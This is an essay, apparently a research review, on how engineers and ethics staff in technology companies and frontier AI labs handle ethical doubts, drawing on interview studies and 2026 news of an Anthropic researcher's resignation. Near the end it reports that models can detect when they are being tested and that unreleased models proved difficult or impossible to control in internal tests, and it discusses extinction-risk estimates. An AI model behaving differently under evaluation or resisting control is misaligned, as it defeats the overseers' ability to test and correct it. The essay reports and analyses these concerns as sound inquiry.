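Meritocracy, one of the beliefs that Cech attributes to engineers, appeared in the interviews as the idea that successful engineers must be capable people, so a company can trust them with ethical questions too. Interviewees sometimes described engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic. In the example, the engineers who built the ranking would decide whether it harms parents. Although they understand the software better than anyone, they may know very little about looking for a job after three years at home.

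Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant said there would be no issue with an AI system "if your data is all good" and the team had checked it for fairness. Engineers who think this way might adjust the scores until parents rank as high as other applicants, then consider the problem solved. This would help more parents get interviews, but the team would not have considered whether software should reject applicants before a person reads their applications.

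Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will recognise and reward the best solutions. One executive feared that a company following rules that "kind of don't even exist" would put itself at a disadvantage. Ethics owners who accept that they cannot put the company at a disadvantage propose only what will not hurt sales. For example, an ethics owner might ask for a warning in the user manual when the problem calls for a six-month delay.

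The interviews don't show how many people hold these beliefs, and one engineer said that the industry is not a meritocracy. Some ethics owners may use the industry's language as a tactic. Kate, one of 25 people whom Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product. A researcher who heard only that could mistakenly conclude that she believed in technological solutionism.

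### Responsibility without authority

Ethics staff need such tactics because they usually cannot give orders. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One of them raised unfairness in algorithms and was asked, "Whose job is this?" Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

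Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. Making it someone's paid job is an improvement.

Ali and colleagues found that people with official ethics jobs still had too little authority. Most of their interviewees were current or former ethics staff, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, but their evidence about life inside the companies comes mainly from the interviews. They call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because such staff have to win over their colleagues one at a time. Interviewees thought regulation would strengthen their position.

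Product managers controlled the time and money, and they had launch dates to meet. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when changes were hardest. Companies also rewarded employees for results they could count, such as revenue and monthly users. James, a doctoral student on an internship, had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing activity down, but he never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because of reorganisations, which break up the personal relationships that ethics staff depend on.

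Individuals therefore took the risks. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who had to stop a product just before its launch, with nothing to protect him if he did. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often care most about the work because they have experienced discrimination. Ayesha, a Black woman, said she had to be "thoughtful and diplomatic and graceful" with hostile people. Participants mostly described fear and pressure rather than punishment, but they could point to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

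When Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, several groups recommended, as a remedy, that employees, committees and board members be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. This would give ethics staff real authority, but it would also let one person end the work of many others, so a company would need some way to correct a bad veto.

### Which objections count

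Whether colleagues listen also depends on the kind of evidence a person brings. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with engineers, researchers, open source developers and activists between early 2021 and late 2023. Of the interviewees, 57 were men. The team that scanned its own bodies appears in both this paper and Widder's work with Nafus, so the two studies probably share some participants.

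One engineer was the only woman of colour on a team developing virtual reality software, which showed her hands as white. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the software with one hand. She first cited research suggesting that diversity brings users back. When that failed, she pointed out that the hands did not match her own and that users might mind this even more than she did. She was told that nobody had asked for it, and the team settled on grey hands.

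Widder argues that ethical claims carry more weight in technology companies when people can measure or automate them, and less when they come from personal experience. The virtual reality case supports only the second point, because the engineer also cited research and it did not persuade her company. The case suggests that the company listened mainly to paying customers.

Another interview supports the argument better. An AI engineer complained that filling in a model card was "subjective", because a colleague might answer the same questions differently. His team was building tools to calculate the answers automatically, and he was not sure the task needed a person. He regarded disagreement as a fault in the process. But if two engineers disagree about whether a face recognition model is suitable for use in a school, the company needs to know, and an automated card would not show it.

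Measurement can also force a company to take experience seriously. Widder acknowledges the influence of *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the performance of face recognition systems differed by gender and skin type. A test on many faces can show that one person's bad experience with such a system was not a fluke, but somebody has to believe the first complaint enough to pay for the test. Widder proposes "humble technical practices", meaning measurements accompanied by a clear statement of what they cannot show. For instance, a model card might report error rates for each group and add that the team had not spoken to anyone in those groups.

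### How ethics becomes a form to complete

Ethics specialists often turn to tools and forms because busy engineers will use them. But when Widder asked people which tasks they considered a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, including ethics questionnaires and model cards. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps, and from then on her teammates left them to her. Ethics can evidently become a separate job among engineers even if nobody appoints a specialist.

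Engineers also want to know when an ethical task is finished. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software that compares a model's performance for different groups, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" That is a fair question from people with a deadline, but often no law or standard sets the number, so someone has to decide which errors are acceptable, and for whom.

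Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists may create an "illusion of completion". They compare technology companies with NASA before the 1986 *Challenger* shuttle disaster. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, engineers and managers there followed their risk procedures responsibly and still came to treat repeated warning signs as normal. Yet NASA had a clear idea of what it could not tolerate, such as loss of life, while technology companies have no formal limit on the social harm they will accept.

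Companies also learn from a narrow set of cases. They study one another's public scandals but seldom describe the products they decided not to launch. A checklist based on these scandals will help a team avoid similar ones, but may leave out ordinary harms that never reached the news.

Some forms do lead to scrutiny. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project. If the answers indicated a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. These participants mostly liked the arrangement, and others thought even a simple checklist could alert experts to a project they should discuss with its team. A form is therefore worth having if someone with the authority to change the product reads the answers early enough to do so.

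### More staff, but still a low priority

Most of these interviews took place before 2023, and ethics work has become more regular since. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers and found that awareness has grown. Up to 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but this is less common in later studies. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Comparisons between separate surveys also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence because the samples differ.

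The work has also become more formal. In the earlier studies, someone might discover bias by chance or bring it up in "water cooler conversations". From 2023 onwards, researchers describe established procedures for testing fairness, and engineers, designers and policy analysts with dedicated jobs in responsible AI. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets.

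Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers say that companies often give this work less priority than the rest of AI development. Practitioners describe small teams, short deadlines and burnout, and some fear that their work is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. Start-ups have even less time and money for it than large companies.

That figure counts papers from any year since 2019 that mention the problem, so it does not measure how serious the problem is or whether it has eased. Many participants also work on responsible AI, so self-interest may explain some of their complaints about funding. But some complaints are specific, such as having time for only a superficial bias check, and these are harder to explain that way.

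A company can grow more aware of ethics and still give it low priority. If it doubles its ethics staff while its engineers build three times as many models, the specialists have less time for each model than before.

### Shared values as an alternative

A company could instead try to make ethics part of everyone's job. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 30 employees of five British technology businesses between June 2021 and March 2022. The businesses ranged from a multinational internet provider to a small recruitment start-up, and 13 of the participants worked in engineering roles. Most participants knew their company's values well and said these guided their conduct.

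The companies shared the values of teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting the customer first. Employees used these values to judge one another. If a newcomer behaved selfishly, colleagues would remark in the corridor that this was not very collaborative. One participant said that people were always criticising the company's decisions without fear. A company founder, however, thought of values as "corporatey things", and a graduate recruit called them "corporate garb".

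Maile and colleagues conclude that well-established values can guide ethical conduct, but the values in their study are mostly about how to treat colleagues and customers. When a company sells software that ranks job applicants, its customer is the employer. A team could work well together and please that employer without thinking about the applicants it helps to reject. The habit of challenging the status quo might encourage an engineer to raise the problem, but only if the engineer has already noticed it.

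The evidence also rather favours the companies, which helped select the participants. The researchers presented the study as one about character strengths and values, which may have invited positive answers. They report no case in which a company value led a team to change or withdraw a harmful product, and they did not compare companies with and without ethics staff. Their results therefore can't show that shared values work better than specialists.

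### Whether specialists let others feel excused

Specialists have knowledge that many engineers lack. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which practitioners tried to prevent discrimination by removing sex from the data, although a model can still infer it from other details. In a 2023 study, many practitioners calculated every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them and then tried to use the ones they chose as proof that a model was fair. A specialist would probably notice these mistakes and would have time to look for them.

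The worry is that when ethics is a separate job, everyone else will stop looking for problems. Research on banks gives some reason for this worry. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators tried to limit risk-taking. Banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets, then rose sharply. In an article from the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that the appointments led other managers to believe someone else was dealing with risk. But the risk officers also favoured derivatives, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from managers who felt excused from watching for risk.

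Some engineers and managers in technology companies do seem to treat ethics as separate from their own work. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even though only those teams understood the model well enough to do it. Academics had repeatedly criticised one large company for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because problems "rarely surface" in a well-managed company.

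Ethics specialists probably give engineers one more person to leave ethical problems to, but many engineers would probably have left them to someone anyway. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six people are too few to generalise from, but the other five could not have felt excused by a team they had never heard of. The machine translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study left bias to the client without mentioning any ethics team.

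None of these studies compares how engineers behaved before and after their company appointed an ethics specialist. Much of the evidence also comes from "champions", people who promote responsible AI, so its descriptions of other engineers are second-hand. Studies of "non-champions", who are neither assigned this work nor strongly want to do it, can help correct this.

Companies could make it harder for engineers to hand ethics work to specialists by placing the specialists inside product teams. Microsoft defended closing one of its ethics teams by saying it had moved people into the teams that build its products. Widder objects that specialists lose one another's support when they work alone and report to technical managers. The 14 people who worked alone in Rakova and colleagues' study were in roughly this position.

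A company could keep a central ethics team and still make engineers do part of the work. Specialists would choose the tests and help interpret the results, while engineers would run the tests and explain their own technical choices. For the software that ranks applicants, a specialist might suggest comparing parents with other applicants, and the engineers would have to find out why the software ranked parents last. Someone would also need the authority to delay the launch until the engineers had an answer.

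## How engineers live with doubts about their work

Some engineers regard their work as morally serious and do not leave its ethical problems to clients, users or specialists. They suspect that the work may do harm, but they carry on with it. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how these engineers feel and how they deal with their doubts, but much less about whether the doubts change the systems they build.

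### Reasonable arguments on both sides

*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on two rounds of interviews with AI developers, 55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Vaast argues that developers have trouble deciding what to do because there can be reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. She calls this moral ambivalence. She builds on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought that moral choices are uncertain by nature and that following rules does not make them less so.

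Suppose a developer is building software that scans an app's messages for signs of suicidal intent. If it flags too few messages, some people who need help won't get it, but if it flags too many, strangers will read the private messages of thousands of people who were only having a bad week. A developer torn between these outcomes has sincere doubts, and a code of ethics that tells engineers to protect both safety and privacy won't resolve them.

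In a talk at the University of Sydney, *Experiencing and addressing moral ambivalence when developing digital technology*, Vaast (2024) distinguished limited, moderate and existential ambivalence. Some developers responded by educating users or other developers, some voiced their concerns, and some quit. Vaast grouped the ways of coping into moral distancing, moral professionalising and moral personalising. In the suicide example, a developer using moral distancing might decide that the app's owner is responsible for who reads the messages. One who professionalises the doubt might treat carefully reporting the software's errors as part of good engineering. One who personalises it might follow their conscience, and leave if necessary.

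Vaast also found that a developer's experience of ambivalence can change over time. The strength of her evidence for this depends on how many people she interviewed in both rounds. Later accounts of the study give 26, but Vaast's abstracts give only the total for each round. If 26 is right, she interviewed 72 different people, and 17 of the 43 she interviewed in 2023 were new.

A difference between the two rounds could therefore come from the newcomers. Only people who took part twice can show whether individual developers' feelings changed, and they may not be typical. On these figures, 29 of the original 55 did not return, and they might well include developers who had left AI in distress.

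### How imagining harm can change an idea

In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues looked at how such doubts begin. They studied 69 professionals who develop new ideas for AI, and built a theory from what these people said instead of testing an existing one. One participant, Ellen, found the possibilities "intriguing and frightening at the same time" and expected "bad actors" to use the technology for purposes its makers never intended.

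According to Hagtvedt and colleagues, the process starts when something in the work surprises the developer. This prompts the developer to imagine the idea's future, including people far removed from the project who might use it or suffer from it. This imagining is "bright" or "dark".

In bright imagining, the developer keeps moral issues separate from the idea. The developer works with few constraints and relies on systematic safeguards to deal with moral issues. In dark imagining, the developer brings moral issues into the design as constraints, which can change the idea itself.

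In a hypothetical example, a developer builds software that reads facial expressions to help autistic people follow conversations, and is surprised to find that it also works on blurred pictures from a ceiling camera. A developer who tends to imagine good outcomes might be delighted and keep improving the accuracy, relying on the company's terms of use to prevent misuse. Another might imagine an employer using the software to check which staff look bored, and so make it run only on the user's own glasses and store nothing. These limits would create new technical problems, such as fitting the model onto a small device, and solving them would lead to a different product.

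Bright imagining isn't necessarily the less responsible form, despite its name. A good safeguard can prevent harm that a worried developer would have missed, and a developer who imagines terrible misuse can still choose a useless constraint. But safeguards added after the design can come too late, as the ethics staff studied by Ali and colleagues found.

Earlier research suggested that creative people tend to ignore moral issues. Some researchers, for instance, read the later accounts of scientists who worked on nuclear weapons as signs of deliberate blindness. But Hagtvedt and colleagues found that AI developers often think deeply about the distant effects of their ideas. The researchers attribute this more to how the work unfolds than to personality. If surprises during the work prompt such thinking, engineers whose work goes to plan may have little to prompt it. Someone who combines existing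 components into a demonstration, as the machine translation engineer did, probably meets fewer surprises than someone inventing a new method.

The study doesn't show whether dark imagining leads to safer products. To find out, someone would have to compare the products the two kinds of developer released.

### A team that measured pavements

For *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025), Sonja Rattay joined technical teams in the innovation department of a large European city in autumn 2023. She spent five weeks with them in person and attended meetings online for three months in total before and after. She carried out 13 interviews, sat in on 30 team meetings and 15 others, and helped design a route planner for people with limited mobility.

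The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data about five years earlier, and its ethics experts had turned the principles into a workshop. In it, a team says what its project is for and whom it serves, scores itself on each of the manifesto's values, and decides how to reduce the risks it finds. The team is supposed to repeat the workshop for every new project. The paper focuses on one team of five, whom it calls Sarah, Paul, Nadine, Eli and Johan.

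This team had built a computer vision model to measure how much of each pavement people can use. Trees, signs, roadworks and badly parked vehicles narrow the pavements, and wheelchair users need to know where the gaps are too small. The team then realised that the model could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flower pots. Officials could use it to fine residents whose pots were in nobody's way, or to fine cyclists without giving them anywhere else to park. Paul said the team had meant well, but afterwards he wondered, "should we even do this?"

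Rattay and colleagues use this kind of episode to explain moral stress. Their definition, from management research, emphasises a person's "uncertainty about his or her ability to fulfill relevant moral obligations". Paul and his colleagues felt obliged to help wheelchair users and to avoid helping the city punish people pointlessly. They tried to make sure others recognised the risk of misuse, but they wanted to be open about their models and perhaps share them. They could not control what others would then do with the models, so they could not tell whether they had met their obligations.

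The workshops had made such doubts more likely. The city's legal staff dealt with compliance, while the workshops taught the team to notice plans that were lawful but troubling. Johan said you could make a project meet all the regulations while "your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". The team gained no new power to stop such a project, and a manager still had to make the final choice.

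This may help explain why the technical-social divide lasts. Engineers who think only the technical part is their business will miss some problems, but they also avoid the strain of seeing problems they can't fix.

### The person who has to write it down

Much of the strain fell on Nadine, a data scientist the team had chosen as its ethics owner. After each workshop she turned the ideas into tasks for the backlog, the list from which the team picked its work every three weeks. The team would not consider anything sizeable that wasn't on it.

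One idea was to plan the route app around a second kind of user with more complicated needs. Nadine added to the task that a designer should take part, because she worried that somebody would forget. In doing so, she decided on her own initiative who would influence the project. She said that she took responsibility very seriously and that the title that came with the role was "just too much on my shoulder". Her colleagues eased the burden by reviewing one another's work and discussing problems openly, which she appreciated.

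Rattay and colleagues consider the city's effort a success because the team kept using the workshops and pushed for changes to its projects. They also argue that moral stress can explain why so many other attempts at responsible development fail. This team is weak evidence for that claim because it felt the stress and carried on, and a team that gave up would be more informative. Rattay also worked with a second team, but the paper focuses on the one that kept working with the toolkit.

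Some of the signs of stress are also ambiguous. Team members asked Rattay what they were doing wrong, and the paper treats this as an expression of moral stress. But people who invite an expert to visit often ask for criticism, partly to be polite. Nadine's complaint about her role is better evidence, because she named the burden herself.

In her doctoral thesis, *You are doing it wrong*, Rattay (2024) argues that attempts to make engineers more ethical must allow for this distress and also begin earlier, with what engineers expect technology to do for society. Otherwise engineers will interpret new values to fit their existing expectations. For example, the city's manifesto said the use of data should benefit everybody. An engineer who already believes AI will improve public services could read that as a reason to build more AI.

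### Redesigning, postponing, compartmentalising and leaving

Engineers can address a doubt by redesigning what users get. Nadine tried this when she brought in a designer, as did the anti-trafficking team when it left photographs out of its screening tool. This works when the engineer controls the design and the doubt is about how to build something.

Improving the software works less well when the doubt is about whether to build it at all. Nadine wondered whether an app that guides people around bad pavements would take the pressure off other departments to repair them. A better app would not remove that worry and might make it worse. The team decided to keep the problem in its documentation and added a task to its ideas board to share data on obstacles with officials.

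That may have been a sensible next step or a way of postponing the problem, since a task on a board commits nobody until someone has time to do it. Postponing can also be a quiet refusal, as when the engineers asked to track garment workers let the project lapse. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether engineers are delaying a harmful project or delaying their response to it, because in both cases nothing happens for months.

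Compartmentalising means setting a doubt aside to get on with the technical work. Bright imagining can have this effect, and the deepfake developer who tried not to read what his users were making did it deliberately. This is reasonable if someone competent is dealing with the concern the engineer has set aside. An engineer can check by asking who that person is and what they have done so far. If nobody can say, the engineer has set the concern aside without handing it to anyone else.

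Leaving ends an engineer's own part in the work. Some developers in Vaast's study left, as did three in Griffin's. *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of its race with OpenAI. A resignation may also warn others, but the project usually continues, perhaps with a replacement who has fewer doubts. Because some engineers leave, a study that recruits only people now working in AI will miss those whose doubts were strongest.

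### Does discomfort lead to action?

Regret is common among developers, but it does not reliably stop them from building morally questionable features. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a study of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet three-quarters of developers would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms. If both figures describe the same 421 people, more than a quarter of them must have felt such regret and also be willing to build such a feature.

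These developers are not necessarily hypocrites. They may regret one project and see nothing wrong with another, and some restrictions, such as parental controls, are easy to defend. Also, the question about the feature was hypothetical.

Doubt may even make it easier to go along with an employer. *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*, a 2026 survey of 101 technology professionals, used short invented cases to test support for unethical acts that help an employer. Thirty-five per cent supported at least one, and support was 22.1 per cent higher when conditions were uncertain. Uncertainty made the city's team anxious, but it seems to have made the survey respondents more permissive. An engineer who can't tell whether a feature will hurt anyone may worry about it and still give the company the benefit of the doubt.

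Discomfort could also replace action more directly, since someone who feels bad about a project may take the feeling as proof of a good conscience and do nothing else. A team can also discuss its doubts instead of acting on them. When managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, the city's team asked who it was for and why they were building it. They asked in an ethics workshop, again when refining the backlog, and again when planning the next three weeks' work, which suggests that nobody with the authority to answer had done so.

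But Nadine probably would not have added a designer to the task if she had not been worried. Discomfort seems to help most when people can do something specific about the problem, which depends as much on their job as on them. After the measuring project, Eli, the junior analyst, began to notice bicycles blocking the pavements. She took care where she parked her own and moved other people's when she could. That helps the next person in a wheelchair, but a considerate neighbour would do the same, and it makes no use of her position in the city's technical team.

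None of these studies can show how often doubts lead to better systems. Vaast and Hagtvedt and colleagues relied on what developers told them. Rattay observed a team at work, but her analysis focuses more on the emotions around its decisions than on the results. She reports that Nadine put the second kind of user on the backlog, but not whether that user ever got a better route.

To find out whether discomfort helps engineers act on their doubts, a researcher could list every concern that a team raises in its workshops, ask members how much each one troubles them, and check the team's backlog a year later to see which had led to a change in the software. If the most troubling concerns led to changes more often than the others, discomfort would probably be helping. If the team mostly kept discussing them, discomfort would more likely be taking the place of a decision.

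## Why people at frontier labs build what they think is dangerous

Some people at the frontier labs believe AI could kill everyone, and they think this makes it more important that people like them build it. The city team that measured pavements kept working despite its doubts, but these people see the danger as a reason to do the work. Unlike the machine translation engineer, who left the consequences of his work to the client, they feel responsible for how AI turns out for the whole world.

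### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a self-improving system could build better versions of itself.

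Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon gave different reasons why people at OpenAI and Anthropic continued their work. He thought OpenAI staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

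Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post, in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story, reports that he then pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present models have little chance of gaining such power. His estimate is therefore about models that nobody has built yet.

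Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also agreed with Coxon, speaking for himself. He wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

All three men thought the danger was real, yet Coxon left and the other two stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests that Coxon no longer thought the reasoning about competitors justified the work, while Hubinger still did. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Many people would share that reaction, since they would normally expect someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody to stop.

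Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. He did urge other researchers to "call for different conditions", though that leaves open what the conditions should be.

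### What kinds of evidence there are

Little academic research on these people has been published so far. Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, has done fieldwork among machine learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Encoding the Future*, a project the Wenner-Gren Foundation agreed to fund in April 2024, he set out to study the place of two imagined futures in their working and private lives. In one, humanity flourishes because of AI, and in the other, AI destroys civilisation.

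According to a short NYU profile of Spencer Kaplan, the people he studied often describe the systems they build as beyond comprehension and control. But Kaplan does not seem to have published his findings yet. His Foresight Institute profile describes him as still writing the ethnography, and lists only articles about blockchain and the Burning Man festival. It is therefore too early to know how many people told him this, or how they reconciled it with their work.

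In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study the wider community that some lab staff belong to. This community draws on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), concern for the very long-term future and the study of threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people with these interests now form one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions.

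The study's introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about AI, joins a reading group, decides to work on the risks and takes a job building language models. For this student, worrying about AI and building it are parts of one career. The study explains how such a career might come about, but it examines the community's practices and does not show how many lab employees have followed this route.

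Jasmine Sun's interviews are journalism, although she calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She spoke for about an hour each with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends or acquaintances, and asked how hopeful or fearful they were. She described these conversations in June 2026 to Zershaaneh Qureshi on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The interviews were off the record, so readers can't check who she spoke to or what they said. But people who speak privately have less reason to advertise their employer, so her interviews are useful evidence on whether the fears are sincere.

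Sincerity matters because critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, or to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He gave up money to speak, leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Hubinger's post would also be odd as advertising, because a company preparing to go public gains little when its head of alignment says it has no plan.

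Even sincere public statements come only from people who chose to make them. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for regulation and a slower pace, but the number of signatures does not show what share of the workforce agreed. Surveys of other experts help only a little. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can be concerned and conclude that nobody should build the technology, so the survey does not show how many experts treat the danger as a reason to build it.

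### Somebody will build it anyway

Many of the researchers Sun met thought that someone was bound to build superintelligence. They reasoned that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would stay in it. The deepfake developers in Widder and colleagues' study defended their software the same way.

An engineer who says this may mean that the company would hire someone else. That is hard to reconcile with what the labs pay. Sun mentions $100 million packages for researchers whom one lab lures from another, and attributes them to how few people can do the work. If someone like that leaves, the work probably slows down a little. An engineer who is easy to replace has a better excuse, but can't also claim that staying makes the technology much safer.

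The argument is stronger when applied to whole companies, because if one stopped, the others probably would continue. But it does not justify going as fast as possible, and it does not rule out all of them stopping together. Each company also gives the others a reason to continue. Coxon told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" at work about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

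Sun objects to the belief that technology follows a fixed path. The designers of the early internet chose to make it open, and DeepMind was running out of money until one investor, Luke Nosek, backed it because he believed in its goal. These cases show that a few people can change how and when a technology arrives, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have prevented it.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case similar to that of an engineer who is right that leaving would change nothing. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. Williams accepted that the world might go slightly better if George took the job, but he thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. On that view, "somebody will do it anyway" is relevant but does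 not settle whether George should do it.

### Careful people should lead

Another argument is that the most careful people should be in front, where they can set an example and decide how others may use the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has presented itself as the more responsible lab ever since, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. Sun gives the idea some support, arguing that leaders of frontier labs can afford to act on principle because so few companies can build the best models. She cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies even though the sales would make money.

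The objection is that a careful company also speeds up the race by joining it. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 6 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins with an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 9 per cent. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds four percentage points to both figures, the risk is 13 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real figures, so people on both sides rely on judgement about how competitors behave.

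People are also poor judges of their own carefulness, and staff at several labs could each believe that their lab ought to win. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses the term "safety-washing" for company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the good people who must build the technology before bad people do. The charge may be unfair to individual researchers, but a company can use this argument to justify going faster however dangerous the work becomes.

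A willingness to fall behind would distinguish a careful company. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and that it delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Such delays, particularly those that benefit a competitor, are better evidence of care than statements of concern.

### Safety research needs the strongest models

Some problems appear only in very capable models. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. A researcher who has only a weaker model may never see this behaviour. Outsiders also can't build their own frontier models, because training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. The Montreal professor David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers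 therefore feel they have to work in industry.

This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to strong models, but not for a company to keep making stronger ones. A lab could stop at its current model and study it until researchers understood it. The argument also fits some employees better than others. Hubinger studies alignment, whereas Coxon worked on pretraining, which mainly makes models more capable.

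Working at a lab doesn't guarantee access. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. The public may not learn what employees who do have access find. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read research before publication and mostly commented on how it would look. Researchers there learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to pass this review.

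More ambitiously, executives at both companies hope that stronger models will work out how to make later models safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made this case. But people would have to trust a model's advice on alignment before they knew whether the model itself was aligned. They might manage this by checking each step, if the steps were small enough and they had time. Pachocki seems to recognise the problem, because he also calls a race towards self-improving AI risky and favours binding rules to slow all the companies down.

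### The benefits are large

Sun thought the most common view at the labs was that the harms are real but the benefits will be much greater. Researchers told her that AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from unpleasant work. Some large benefits have already arrived, at least in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

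A large benefit can justify a large risk, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation. But most of the people whom AI puts at risk have not agreed to it, and they may not want what the researchers are offering. Sun says that a guaranteed income without work is very unpopular with the American public, and that many people do not want to live forever.

She also asked researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all thought there would not be many jobs left and had no idea how someone outside their industry should get through the next few years, even though they expect the technology to go well in the end.

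The size of the benefits is also not an argument for speed. Most cures would be as valuable if they came five years later, except to the people who die in those five years. That exception is serious and probably the best reason for haste. But a catastrophe would kill the patients along with everyone else, so the choice depends on how much safer a delay would make the technology.

Some of the people Sun met also wanted a financial stake in AI because they expected those without one to lose any economic power. She knows of young people who joined labs for this reason, and a friend at Berkeley told her that about half of her doctoral cohort planned to graduate early to work at one. Wanting the money does not make an engineer's arguments wrong, but it is a reason for the engineer to check them more carefully, because they all support keeping a very well-paid job.

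### Doubts about the strongest models

By November 2026 some staff had these worries about models their companies had already trained. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

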